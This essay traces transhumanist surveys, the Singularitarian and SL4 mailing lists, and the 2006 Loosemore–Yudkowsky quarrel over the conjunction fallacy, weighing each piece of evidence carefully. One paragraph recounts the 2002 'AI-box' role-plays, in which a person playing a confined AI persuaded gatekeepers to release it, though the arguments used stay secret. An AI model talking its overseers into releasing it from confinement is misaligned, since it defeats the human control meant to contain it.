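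Some of the same men may have answered all three surveys, so the results confirm one another less strongly than results from three independent samples would. Hughes had led the WTA and, according to *Leadership changes at the WTA* (2006), stepped down as executive director mainly to spend more time on the IEET. Seven years later, a third of the technoprogressives who answered the IEET's survey belonged to Humanity+, the renamed WTA. Pellissier, the IEET's managing director, advertised the Terasem survey on the IEET's site.

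### A test for transhumanists

Hughes distinguished two ways to define a belief system. One could look up its official doctrine, or one could ask the people who claimed to hold it what they believed. He used the WTA's replies for the second approach, looking for ten statements that would let people work out whether they were transhumanists. He chose the ones on which members agreed most:

| Statement, in brief | Members agreeing |
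|---|---|
| People have a right to extend their mental and physical abilities with technology | 95% |
| Openness to new technology works better than banning it | 94% |
| Progress will come from human effort, not divine help | 93% |
| Much greater human intelligence would be good | 92% |
| Life's meaning comes from human responsibility, not revelation | 86% |
| Women should have a right to abortion | 83% |
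| The well-being of all sentient beings matters, including artificial ones | 81% |
| Living for hundreds of years would be good | 80% |
| I would consider uploading my mind to a computer if it were my only way to stay conscious | 78% |
| Parents should be able to have children by cloning once it is safe | 76% |

Hughes proposed that anyone who agreed with at least half was probably a transhumanist. This rule included 96 percent of the transhumanists surveyed.

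The high score is not very impressive, because Hughes had chosen statements that members agreed with and then tried the test on the same members. The average respondent agreed with between eight and nine of the ten, so a pass mark of five was easy to reach. If members' answers to the statements had been independent of one another, only about one in a thousand would have failed, rather than 4 percent. A small group of members must therefore have rejected much of the list.

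The test's *false negative rate*, the share of transhumanists it misses, is 4 percent in this survey. A survey of members can't measure the *false positive rate*, the share of non-transhumanists who pass, because everyone surveyed is supposed to pass.

Suppose a town of 10,000 people contains 100 transhumanists. The test passes 96 of them. What a pass means then depends on the other 9,900 people:

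| Share of the others who pass | Others who pass | Everyone who passes | Share of passers who are transhumanists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 195 | 49% |
| 30% | 2,970 | 3,066 | 3% |

In both cases the test identifies 96 percent of the town's transhumanists, but a person who passes has an almost even chance of being a transhumanist in one case and about a one in thirty chance in the other.

Many others would probably pass. A secular voter who supports abortion rights, welcomes new technology, cares about all sentient beings and finds meaning without revelation could agree with five of the statements, and so pass without wanting to live to 300 or upload their mind. Many WTA members felt that nobody could be both a theist and a transhumanist, but Hughes disagreed. Under his rule, a believer could reject both statements about divine help and revelation and still pass comfortably.

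The IEET's survey offers some evidence about people outside the core group. Among respondents who did not call themselves technoprogressives, 62 percent thought it would be good to live in good health for hundreds of years, 47 percent supported cloning once it was safe, and 43 percent would upload their minds if they had no other way to continue. These questions closely resemble three on Hughes's list. But these respondents followed a transhumanist-leaning institute, and some were transhumanists with different politics, so they probably agreed more often than the general public would.

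### Bainbridge's mixed sample

The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge deliberately surveyed both sympathisers and likely opponents. *The Transhuman Heresy* (Bainbridge, 2005) describes a pilot questionnaire that he handed out at the WTA's 2003 conference and then in classes at religious colleges and a secular university. He collected 435 responses, which Hughes rounded to 430. Bainbridge asked different questions from the WTA, so his results can't be used to calculate the false positive rate of Hughes's test.

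Respondents read seven short stories about people who wanted, for example, to freeze themselves, clone themselves or have their minds scanned into a computer, and judged whether each plan was good. Those with no doubt that God existed approved of 26 percent of the plans on average, compared with 39 percent for everyone else. Bainbridge concluded that very religious people might be substantially more likely to reject these technologies. Hughes, who wanted religious allies, cited the study and called the differences "not dramatic". The gap is hard to interpret because Bainbridge had recruited many of the doubters at a transhumanist conference and many of the believers at religious colleges.

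Another of Bainbridge's comparisons avoids this problem and tests the effect of credentials more directly. He randomly varied whether the person in each story was an expert. For instance, the person who chose to be frozen was either a senior medical scientist or a high-school health teacher. Averaged over the seven stories, respondents approved 31 percent of the time when the person was an expert and 33 percent when not. Respondents' trust in real scientists may have mattered more than the character's credentials, since people with a great deal of confidence in the scientific community approved of 42 percent of the plans, compared with 25 percent among those with hardly any.

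### What members expected of the Singularity

In the WTA's third survey, almost a third of respondents predicted that emerging technologies would cause an "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Only 46 percent believed that humans and posthumans could live together in one society. Reynolds, writing for the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of human genetic engineering, took this to mean that many members were happy to promote technologies they expected to do great harm.

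That reading goes too far. People can expect an upheaval without wanting it, and some members may have taken "cataclysmic" to mean merely enormous. Members who did not agree that coexistence was possible may have been unsure. Reynolds himself doubted that respondents had fully thought through their answers. It is safer to conclude that a minority of the WTA members who replied expected a sudden break in history by 2040.

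The IEET repeated the question in 2013 with the date moved to 2050. It also asked respondents whether they supported transhumanism and "singularitarianism", without defining the second term. *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (Hughes 2013) reported that almost half supported both to some extent, while a quarter supported transhumanism alone. Among supporters of singularitarianism, 52 percent expected abrupt, cataclysmic change by 2050, compared with 31 percent of other respondents.

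This statement had the closest link to support for singularitarianism of any in the survey, but it still separated supporters from non-supporters poorly. Nearly half of the supporters did not agree with it. Since supporters made up roughly half the sample, about four in ten of the people who did agree were not supporters. Hughes admitted that it wasn't clear what supporters meant by the Singularity. Some may have expected it to come after 2050 or to be gentle.

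In Hughes's survey, 58 percent of radical leftists supported singularitarianism, against 45 percent of everybody else, although he associated the idea with libertarians who thought it made politics unnecessary. He suggested that the revolutionary left had long hoped for a sudden break that would lead to a new social order.

The Terasem survey found much wider belief in a Singularity, at 56.5 percent, but this may partly reflect the answers it offered. Respondents chose among a few futures for the next 50 to 100 years, and the 56.5 percent chose accelerating progress followed by a Singularity. The main alternative was that humans would "slowly progress", and the rest involved extinction or expansion into space. Someone who expected rapid progress without a Singularity had no obvious answer.

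An earlier IEET poll shows how such percentages can mislead. In September 2009 Mike Treder, a former treasurer of the WTA, wrote that only 6 percent of readers thought a Singularity was certain before mid-century, and praised their scepticism. A reader then pointed out that the software was reporting each statement's share of all the ticks, not the share of readers who had ticked it. In a poll of ten statements, each would score 10 percent even if every reader ticked all of them. Treder apologised and withdrew his interpretation in *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions* (2009).

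Pellissier's recruitment method created a different problem. He relied on announcements by well-connected transhumanists, one of whom notified 5,000 Facebook friends. Amara Angelica, an editor he approached, declined to post a link because of concerns about privacy and the survey's methodology. Yet Brent Allsop called the results "a very powerful expert consensus" on how people should behave, and concluded that one world government should be a priority. Pellissier had asked respondents to predict the form of world government in 100 years, not to recommend one, and only 42 percent chose a single government.

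## The Singularitarian and SL4 mailing lists

Anyone with an email address could join the Extropians list or the WTA's public lists. In April 1999 Yudkowsky, who was 19, opened a list that required his approval to join. He announced it to the Extropians and set out its charter in *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999). The list was for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible", and would cover only specific projects and immediate choices. The covering announcement dates the launch to 11 April, which was a Sunday. The charter gives the date as Sunday, 11 March, and the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* repeats it, but 11 March 1999 was a Thursday.

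### The charter

Yudkowsky admired the Extropians list, which he called the parent of his own. At its best, he wrote, it was a group of very intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock". But he had repeatedly heard three complaints about it: that members spent too little time on what to do now, that none of the people talking had the resources to do anything, and that there were too many poor posts.

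He tried to solve this by choosing the members. Applicants could send him the text of a first post, or a link showing why he should be "begging you to join". Everyone else had to give their name, how long they had known about the Singularity and which projects interested them, along with any skills or resources they could offer, anything they had written on the subject, and any known Singularitarians or Extropians who could vouch for them. Asking for references is an easy and often informative way to assess a stranger, but it favours friends of existing members. A critic from outside these circles would have had trouble finding a referee.

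Yudkowsky was open about applying unequal admission standards, which he described as "sensitive to supply and demand". Because Singularitarians had plenty of intelligence but little money, he expected to relax the requirement of dedication for "any random millionaire who thinks s/he 'might' be interested". Enthusiasts with time to spare but nothing scarce to offer would face the strictest standards of intelligence, relevance and manners. He hoped to attract internet tycoons, science-fiction authors and AI researchers, and thought the tycoons would teach the enthusiasts some pragmatism.

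This policy was sensible for someone trying to fund a project. But it made membership an unreliable sign of ability, because outsiders couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky had admitted someone for their reasoning or their money.

The charter limited what members could argue about and for how long, as well as who could join. Yudkowsky banned discussion of whether a future was desirable in principle, along with nearly all philosophy and ethics, and told anyone who wanted to discuss them to go back to the Extropians. If one member published an article, another could respond and the author could answer, but the exchange then had to stop. A member with more to say could wait at least a week and write a counter-article of equal quality. Members could still point out errors of fact or logic, and Yudkowsky encouraged bystanders to say who was right.

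Members could also vote on what the group believed. Yudkowsky wanted at least 80 percent support before anyone announced publicly what "Singularitarians" thought, and he asked for a ballot option for people who considered the subject unsuitable for a consensus. In an open group, 80 percent support is hard to reach, but screening members can make it much easier. Suppose that 200 people apply to a list and half of them accept some claim about AI. If the list admits 80 of the 100 who accept it and 20 of the 100 who don't, support rises from 50 percent of applicants to 80 percent of members without anyone changing their mind. Yudkowsky selected for "dedication to the Singularity", and people who doubted that one was coming were unlikely to have much, though he did not require agreement with any particular claim about AI.

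He wrote that controlling the list gave him no power to decide who was a Singularitarian, "only the job of guessing".

### Shock levels

Yudkowsky's next list, SL4, took its name from a scale he had devised for ranking people by the most advanced technology they could contemplate calmly:

| Level | Examples of technologies | Typical person, according to Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | Ordinary present-day technology | The average person |
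| SL1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred | Programmers and early adopters |
| SL2 | Medical immortality, travel between planets | Science-fiction fans |
| SL3 | Nanotechnology, human-level AI, mind uploading | Extropians and other transhumanists |
| SL4 | The Singularity, minds far beyond the human | Singularitarians |

An early SL4 member recalls the reasoning behind the scale in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, written more than twenty years later. Yudkowsky had argued on the Extropians list that most people could not think coherently about technology too many levels above what they already knew. On a separate list, people comfortable at the top level could therefore discuss such technology without first getting over their astonishment.

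In October 2000 Yudkowsky complained that nearly everyone had begun to apply the scale to whatever fascinated them. He had meant it to measure what no longer shocked a person, not what the person knew. He joked that New Agers belonged at about level minus three because pyramids could still impress them.

How calmly someone reacts to a technology is a poor guide to whether they have judged it correctly. In *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promoted nanotechnology, told readers that they could find their own level because the levels below it would seem boring and those above it "flaky". It also warned that it was not endorsing any level as correct. The warning was needed because a person may find an idea flaky through lack of imagination or because they have found a mistake in it. A chemist who had studied Drexler's assemblers and concluded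 that they wouldn't work could easily look, on this scale, like someone who hadn't got used to them yet.

*Shock Levels are Point Estimates* raises a different objection, that the scale assumes people who know more about technology always expect more of it. Someone who knows little will dismiss many possible technologies and take many impossible ones seriously. Learning more should correct both errors, so it need not raise the total amount of technology a person expects. The essay makes an exception for the fourth level, which depends on the consequences of one powerful technology, superhuman intelligence, rather than on a long list of inventions.

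### How SL4 treated newcomers

The first message on SL4 went out on 6 February 2000. The list screened people mostly after they had joined, through rules about what they could post. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002), which announced the list's first live chat, Yudkowsky described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and said it preferred advanced subjects to "rehashing the basics".

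SL4's written rules let moderators send anyone who raised a familiar question to the archives or to another list. People unsure whether humans had evolved or arrived by flying saucer could read the list, but were warned that their first post would "probably" be their last. Newcomers were to read for a week, or look through some old messages, before posting. They had to check their spelling and punctuation and avoid one-line replies. The stated reason was that about 200 people read the list in September 2002, so a writer who spent a minute saving each of them two seconds would save more than six minutes in all.

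A subscriber named Mike Deering protested that he had expected a moderator to act like a sheepdog herding strays, not "a sniper picking off the fringe". The moderators liked the comparison enough to add it to the rules, under the heading "Sniper-based moderation".

The chat room was friendlier. SL4's own guide called it "sometimes newbie-friendly" and warned that the helpful person answering a question might be a visitor who thought the Singularity was a kind of fish. A dozen or more people were usually there. The room ran on the same machine as the Extropy Institute's chat room, and many people used both, along with a third room for people interested in immortality. The guide listed scheduled chats in "Singularity Standard Time", the time in Atlanta, where the Singularity Institute was based.

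### Who came

The early member found the Extropians list in the late 1990s, probably through the technology news site Slashdot and an interest in nanobots or cryonics, and later followed Yudkowsky to SL4. The prominent people in the memoir are Finney, More, Drexler, Goertzel, Hanson and Christine Peterson, a co-founder of the Foresight Institute. The member is no longer sure which of them were on the list, so the names are better evidence of SL4's social circle than of its membership. The archive also includes less famous participants, such as the chief executive of a small software company, who recommended an automated telephone assistant in the list's first months.

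Wei Dai, who ran a neighbouring list about the idea that all possible universes exist, also posted to SL4. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, he reported a "very strong correlation" between an interest in his list's ideas and an interest in the Singularity. He was reporting an impression, not survey results, but it suggests that SL4 attracted people who already liked abstract speculation.

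The main subject was artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do the full range of tasks people can, and whether it would be dangerous unless its makers took special care. The memoirist remembers Yudkowsky arguing at length that it would, and says that he eventually persuaded the memoirist but never persuaded some others. Yudkowsky had only recently come to this view. His 1999 charter had called for the greatest possible speed, and the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates his realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to between 2000 and 2003. Many subscribers therefore heard the case for danger from the same man who had been urging haste. His change of mind counts in his favour as a thinker, but it also makes it harder to tell how many subscribers changed theirs because of the arguments and how many because of who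 was making them.

The "AI-box" experiments of 2002 raise a similar difficulty. Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a computer, and a volunteer played a gatekeeper who talked to it by text and decided whether to let it out. The volunteers in March and July, Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, both released it. The players kept the conversations secret, so others had to accept the result without seeing the argument that produced it. The experiments show that a person who expects to refuse may give in, but with only two volunteers, both interested enough to take part, they don't show how often that would happen or whether a trained guard would do the same.

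### From subscribers to donors and staff

The lists helped turn interest in the Singularity into an organisation. In September 1999, subscribers to the Singularitarian list first heard of the document that became *The Plan to Singularity*, in which Yudkowsky proposed founding an institution to carry out the plan. Ten months later, the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins and others founded the Singularity Institute. By April 2001, an Extropians subscriber named Paul was directing people to SL4's archive for the latest discussion of the institute's plans and how it should handle the press.

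The bulletin *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute* (Emerson, 2004) gave SL4's readers an unusually detailed account of the institute's supporters. Tyler Emerson, who had become executive director that March, named every donor from March and April except one who was anonymous. Edwin Evans had given $7,000, Mikko Rauhala $1,200 and two others $200 each, and five people were giving between $10 and $150 a month. If the monthly donors paid in both months, the total was $9,160, about three-quarters of it from Evans. Evans was still a supporter in the winter of 2010–11, when he and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, offered to match up to $125,000 in donations.

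Some volunteers became staff. Michael Anissimov had volunteered for two years when the institute made him its advocacy director in April 2004. Michael Roy Ames, one of nine volunteers whom Emerson thanked by name, set up a Canadian branch the same year so that Canadians could get tax relief on their donations. Michael Wilson, apparently the man who had given one of the $200 donations, was one of the institute's researchers by late 2005. The institute also sent its bulletin to people who had signed up on its website, so some of these supporters may not have come through SL4. But the group was small, and a person could go from reader to volunteer to employee without an outside credential.

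Emerson was also raising $10,000 towards a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky, whom he called "one of the leading experts on the singularity and the development of moral AI". Almost nobody else worked full time on moral AI, so the description was arguably accurate. But a donor who didn't know the field would normally take "leading expert" to mean that other experts had assessed his work, when the judgement came from the organisation that employed him.

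### Not clever enough to help

The institute wanted programmers most of all. In April 2003, Yudkowsky told SL4 that the institute needed "extremely bright" programmers, and the following year Emerson wrote that its development team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky. The team was to build a "seed AI", a program designed to improve itself, once Yudkowsky had finished the theory of how to make it safe. Emerson directed candidates to a page of requirements on SL4's wiki.

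*Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) quotes some of that page. Yudkowsky wrote there that he was tempted to say "a doctorate in AI would be negatively useful", though he would not permanently disqualify anyone for having one. He admitted to writing much of the page for the purpose of "scaring people away", because the people he would eventually hire would need only a hint. A machine-learning researcher who saw the page in 2017 thought a crank had written it, and so came to think poorly of everything associated with Yudkowsky, including effective altruism. When asked about the page that year, Yudkowsky did not retract it, but compared it to an old scientific paper whose author would now put things differently.

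The page probably deterred some suitable people too. Recruiters for the institute later acknowledged that more than one brilliant and capable person had not got in touch for fear of not being good enough. One reader said the page "smacked of 'only the cool kids can play with us'". A warning like this is most likely to deter people who doubt themselves, while confident people with poor judgement are likely to apply anyway.

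Many of the members who stayed were convinced that the danger was real, but the memoirist writes that it became clear "we were all too stupid to help". In one exchange, Yudkowsky became so frustrated with the memoirist's attempts at basic probability that he wrote a guide to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in light of new evidence.

That guide, *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning* (2003), opens with a breast-cancer screening problem that works like Hughes's test for transhumanists. Few of the women have cancer, so most of the positive results are false. A woman who tests positive has just under an 8 percent chance of having cancer, and Yudkowsky noted that only about 15 percent of doctors get this right.

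If most doctors fail at such a problem, failing at it is weak evidence that a person is too stupid to do research. The memoirist also came to a gentler conclusion, that the members were intelligent enough but "just didn't know how to think very good". Yudkowsky seems to have reached a similar view. Deku-shrub writes in *History of Less Wrong* that after failing to teach people Bayes' theorem, Yudkowsky largely stopped posting to SL4 and worked on the research himself. When that went more slowly than he had hoped, he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the research required.

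Little outside evidence supported the members' low opinion of themselves. Yudkowsky had started the list, defined the problem and set the standard, and there was no finished theory or working system to compare anyone's contribution with, including his. Some members may well have lacked the ability to do the work, but others may have given up because Yudkowsky, who had the highest standing in the group, was disappointed in them.

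### Decline and closure

The memoirist says SL4 began to fade after a couple of years as people moved to the chat room, which went quiet when Yudkowsky stopped visiting. But the list lasted longer than this suggests, and members were still arguing fiercely on it in 2006. By then blogs were drawing discussion away. One member later said he had commented on Overcoming Bias instead of posting to SL4 because many potential readers would not bother to subscribe to a mailing list.

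In its last years, SL4 was useful mainly for announcements. In *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)*, Klein (2008) addressed the list's readers as "My fellow Singularitarians" and invited them to the institute's annual conference. The speakers included Minsky, the chief technology officer of Intel and a robotics professor from MIT. The conference had room for 500 people, more than twice SL4's readership in 2002. There the institute met the researchers and rich investors whom Yudkowsky had hoped to attract in 1999, without requiring them to apply to a mailing list.

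In March 2011 a subscriber proposed formally closing the list and preserving its archive. The response was mixed and muted. He then posted figures showing that LessWrong was about a thousand times more active. When another member asked whether he meant to keep complaining until the list closed, he said that he had made his case and would leave after a month. He left as planned, reporting that only spam had arrived since his last message. Several people cared more about the archive, which was still a concern a decade later. In *SL4 in more legible format* (2021), the AI researcher Richard Ngo offered to pay for a readable copy. A volunteer downloaded every message into a single 128-megabyte file, which crashed his browser.

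Former members disagreed about how good the list had been. One fondly remembered Dai's exchanges with Yudkowsky, Justin Corwin's reports on his own AI-box experiments, and Rolf Nelson's proposal for deterring a hostile AI. The man who had proposed closing the list complained of repetition and a lack of moderation. Another reader thought the discussion had been significantly worse than on LessWrong, with more bad messages and fewer good ones, but admitted that he hadn't controlled for the choice of topics or anything else.

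Complaints of repetition and lax moderation are odd for a list that refused to go over the basics and boasted of its snipers. The moderators may have become less active over time, or the rules may never have worked as well as the people who wrote them believed. LessWrong let anyone register and relied on readers' votes to hide poor comments. If its discussions were better, good discussion did not require strict entry rules, though LessWrong also had far more people to draw on.

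Screening surely spared SL4's readers many confused messages. How many good objections it kept out is much harder to determine, because people who never applied, or who left after a chilly reply to their first post, are missing from the archive. A reader who finds broad agreement there about the dangers of AI can't tell how much of it came from argument and how much from the departure of people who disagreed. Richard Loosemore, a critic who said he had the relevant expertise, did leave a long record; he was banned from the list in August 2006.

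## The dispute over Richard Loosemore's expertise on SL4, 2006

Loosemore had been arguing with SL4's leading members for about a year before Yudkowsky banned him. They first argued about how to build a mind. In *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, posted in September 2005, Loosemore (2005) tried to explain why AI researchers should study complex systems, whose many simple parts interact in ways that are hard to predict. The next day Loosemore compared Yudkowsky's reasoning to that of the Ptolemaic astronomers, who could always add another circle to explain a planet's path but were wrong about what moved it.

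That October, Loosemore proposed software that would let a non-programmer build a hundred different designs for a mind, run them on the same data and compare them, all within a week. Michael Wilson, another subscriber, answered that nobody could specify so many designs so fast unless they were very simple or nearly alike. Loosemore said Wilson had no workable theory of safe AI, only "armchair speculation". Wilson agreed that he had none and wasn't working on one, but said that such theories take years and that he could see the Singularity Institute making steady progress.

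### The Linda problem

In May 2006, during a discussion of how far to trust predictions by Kurzweil and others, Yudkowsky posted part of a chapter he had written for a book Bostrom was editing. It described an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which 142 students at the University of British Columbia read about a woman named Linda. She was 31, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students then judged whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second.

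That answer breaks a rule of probability:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Every woman who is both a bank teller and a feminist is a bank teller, so the first group can't be larger than the second. Suppose that 1,000 women fit Linda's description, with these invented numbers:

| Group | Women | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 50 | 5% |
| Bank tellers active in the feminist movement | 40 | 4% |
| Bank tellers not active in it | 10 | 1% |

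Most students had in effect ranked the 4 percent above the 5 percent. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. It matters in forecasting because added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. A prediction that needs five developments, each 80 percent likely given the ones before it, has about a one in three chance of coming true.

### What the experiments had already tested

In *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, Loosemore (2006) thought the students had probably understood the question differently. In ordinary conversation people fill in what a speaker leaves out, so someone who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" may take the shorter phrase to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist. Students who read it that way would have been comparing 4 percent with 1 percent, and their answer would have been correct.

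He wrote that his reading would have to be tested, and that perhaps somebody had already done the experiment.

Tversky and Kahneman had done it in 1983 by changing the shorter statement to say Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, and 57 percent of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. The lower figure suggests that Loosemore's reading accounts for some of the original answers, but it can't account for most of them.

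They had also tried a version with no Linda in it. Students bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones, and won $25 if the sequence they had picked turned up somewhere in twenty rolls. The choices were:

1. RGRRR
2. GRGRRR
3. GRRRRR

The second sequence is the first with an extra G in front, so it can't appear unless the first does. The chance that any given five rolls produce the first is 2/243, or about 0.8 percent. The chance that any given six rolls produce the second is two-thirds of that. Yet 65 percent of the students who played for real money chose the second, apparently because its larger share of greens looks more typical of a mostly green die.

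When the argument resumed in August, Loosemore tried a version of this problem and picked the second sequence. He explained that he had been rushing, had noticed the proportions of Gs and Rs, and had missed that one string was shorter. He thought this showed that such mistakes could have better explanations than "irrational stupidity". Yudkowsky replied that Loosemore had described the standard result and its standard explanation, the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how probable something is by how typical it looks.

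Yudkowsky was right about that. But Loosemore's larger point was that such shortcuts may be part of powerful mental machinery that people need. Yudkowsky agreed that the shortcuts are often useful, so the two men disagreed less on this than their tone suggested.

Loosemore's first objection didn't apply to another experiment in Yudkowsky's excerpt. One group of students rated the chance of a flood in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. A separate group rated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood, and gave higher probabilities. Neither group saw the other's question, so nobody could have inferred a contrast. Loosemore suggested that the first group had simply not thought of earthquakes. That is a plausible explanation of the mistake, but the ratings were still wrong, because a flood in California is also a flood in North America.

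### What psychologists still disputed

A different objection had much stronger support in 2006. In everyday speech, "probable" can mean plausible, or well supported by what one has just heard. A student who reads the word that way makes no error in picking the feminist bank teller, because the description supports that answer better. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (1999), Hertwig and Gigerenzer reported studies in which people gave the word such nonmathematical meanings. When people were asked for frequencies instead, such as a number of women out of a fixed total, they broke the rule much less often.

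After Yudkowsky presented the fallacy at the 2009 Singularity Summit, an outside reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) independently made the same complaint, calling it "a ridiculous example" because "plausible does not mean probable". The die experiment is a problem for this objection, because the students were choosing a bet and did not have to interpret the word "probable".

Psychologists continued to debate the conjunction fallacy after the quarrel ended. Tentori and Crupi (2012), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, responded to colleagues who had attributed the effect to ambiguity in the word "and". Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, described the fallacy as reliable but very uneven, with rates of 80 percent or more for some events and close to zero for others. They attributed it to random noise in otherwise sound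 estimates. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018), in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, disputed calling the effect a fallacy. The pattern of answers is about as well established as anything in the psychology of judgement, but its meaning for human rationality remains contested.

Only this second issue mattered for AI. In May Loosemore had warned that a researcher who sees human thought as badly done probability might overlook whatever makes it work and design the wrong kind of machine. No interpretation of the Linda problem can show whether he was right.

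### Colleagues against books

Yudkowsky had told Loosemore that his reading was an old hypothesis, "disconfirmed a dozen ways from Tuesday", and that he should read the literature before making up interpretations. Loosemore replied that he had discussed these issues at length with Mike Oaksford, a psychologist of reasoning he had known at two British universities, and to a lesser extent with Oaksford's collaborator Nick Chater. He added that in 1987 he had extensively analysed the work of Philip Johnson-Laird, another leading figure in the field. He also listed other researchers who, he said, would disagree with Yudkowsky or sympathise with him.

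Yudkowsky, who had no degree, relied on two standard collections of research, *Judgment Under Uncertainty* and *Heuristics and Biases*. He looked up two researchers Loosemore had named, Oaksford and Johnson-Laird, and found no papers by them in the field. He concluded that Loosemore did not know which field they were discussing. He wrote that he would not call this bluffing, because Loosemore had no idea that the field existed.

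Loosemore could well have gained what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise from his conversations, but SL4's readers had no way to check those conversations. His own message from May counted against him, because somebody who knew the 1983 paper well would have known that its authors had tested the "not a feminist" reading. Yudkowsky's excerpt had also cited that paper. Still, a cognitive scientist can know the subject without knowing or remembering one paper.

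Yudkowsky's check was thin too. Loosemore had also cited a 2002 article by Maule and Hodgkinson with "heuristics" and "biases" in its title. Yudkowsky said he was presenting "the mainstream conclusions of an experimental science", which was truer of the results than of their interpretation. He knew of a rival school, the "fast and frugal" researchers led by Gigerenzer, who study why heuristics work. Gigerenzer's work would have supported Loosemore best, but Loosemore did not cite it. Yudkowsky mentioned the school only as further proof of Loosemore's ignorance, remarking that he showed no sign of having heard of it.

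Subscribers who hadn't read the books learned little from this exchange about who was right. Yudkowsky's reply of 25 August described none of the tests of Loosemore's interpretation. A sentence on the "whether or not" version would have helped such subscribers more than either man's list of names. Yudkowsky made the case properly a year later, in the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* and a September 2007 follow-up on how the experimenters had ruled out other explanations.

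### The ban

Yudkowsky was a party to the dispute and also controlled the list. On 26 August, Loosemore (2006) reposted his objection from May in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, as the ninth part of a series. Yudkowsky banned him that month.

Yudkowsky and Loosemore give different reasons for the ban. Yudkowsky later said Loosemore had claimed to be an experienced cognitive scientist who knew all about the conjunction fallacy, and that this was obviously false. Loosemore says he had offered to accept the verdict of an outside expert, whom anyone on the list could propose, and that Yudkowsky banned him only after this offer. He says Yudkowsky soon afterwards told members to stop discussing the matter.

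The offer of arbitration made sense because by August the two men were arguing about what the published research said and whether Loosemore knew it. A psychologist who studied judgement could have answered both questions in an afternoon. Most subjects discussed on SL4 had no such referee. Some people who read the exchange years later thought the offer was obnoxious because facts and logic should decide a scientific argument, which is usually a good principle.

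Former subscribers remember the episode differently. One recalled that Loosemore disagreed often and undiplomatically, but that Yudkowsky dismissed him as a troll instead of addressing his arguments. By this account, traffic on SL4 dropped for months and many people moved to a new list that Goertzel started. Another thought Yudkowsky was basically correct but the ban was "more than a little bit disproportionate". Even if traffic dropped as much as the first subscriber remembered, people may have left because they sympathized with Loosemore or because they were tired of the fight.

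### The ban as evidence in 2012

Loosemore argued on LessWrong that Yudkowsky misunderstood the philosopher David Chalmers. In April 2012 he complained on Facebook that all his comments had gone "to the trash" within a day. Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's executive director, replied that nobody had deleted them. Readers had voted them down, and the site collapsed low-scoring comments, but anyone could still open them with a click. Muehlhauser called Loosemore's account misleading "to the point of being dishonest" and likened it to the messages that had led to the SL4 ban.

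Muehlhauser's correction was fair, because a collapsed comment is not in the trash. Loosemore answered that voting a dissenter out of sight is also a kind of censorship, and compared it to members of a parliament shouting whenever one of them rose to speak. People can reasonably disagree about that. Muehlhauser's reference to 2006 added nothing to the correction. Loosemore denied having been dishonest then, and said Muehlhauser was attacking his character by treating an old accusation as established fact. Muehlhauser later said he regretted raising the issue with Loosemore at all.

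A few weeks later the quarrel resumed in the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Loosemore criticized the institute's assumption that advanced AI would pursue a *utility function*, a formula that scores possible outcomes. He thought a machine built that way might be too unstable ever to reach human intelligence, and that a different kind of motivation might be very stable and therefore safe. One reader replied that a stable system need not be friendly, which is a good objection.

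Few others took up the technical point. Most of the discussion was about Loosemore himself, partly because his own comment also brought up the ban and called the institute "cult-like". One reader advised him to repost any rigorous criticism under a pseudonym, without mentioning his credentials or grievances. This was sensible advice for getting an argument judged on its merits, but it also implied that readers were unlikely to judge it that way if he used his own name.

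Loosemore again cited his credentials, which included teaching mathematics and physics at Wells College in New York State and writing a book chapter with Goertzel. On another occasion Yudkowsky warned LessWrong's readers, in insulting terms, against spending time on Loosemore. A defender credited Loosemore with about twenty refereed papers on AI. Another reader looked for them and found considerably fewer on AI, but still enough to call him an expert. Yudkowsky opened one, on dyslexia and neural networks, and objected that it contained no mathematics. In 2006 Loosemore had claimed to know about psychology, so this objection was weaker than it would have been against a mathematician.

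### Chalmers and other critics

Chalmers is known for an argument about "zombies", imaginary beings physically identical to people but with no conscious experience. If such beings are possible, he argues, then physical facts alone don't explain consciousness. Yudkowsky had written an essay against this argument. According to Loosemore, Chalmers joined the discussion on LessWrong and said that Yudkowsky had misunderstood him, much as Loosemore had been saying. Muehlhauser said Chalmers got a warmer reception because readers found his comments valuable even when they disagreed.

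LessWrong's readers were evidently willing to hear from a critic of Yudkowsky. They may have deferred to Chalmers because he was a famous philosopher, but he also knew his own argument better than anyone else did. He may have put the point more clearly or politely than Loosemore, and he had not been banned. The two critics differed in so many ways that nobody can tell how much any one difference affected how they were treated.

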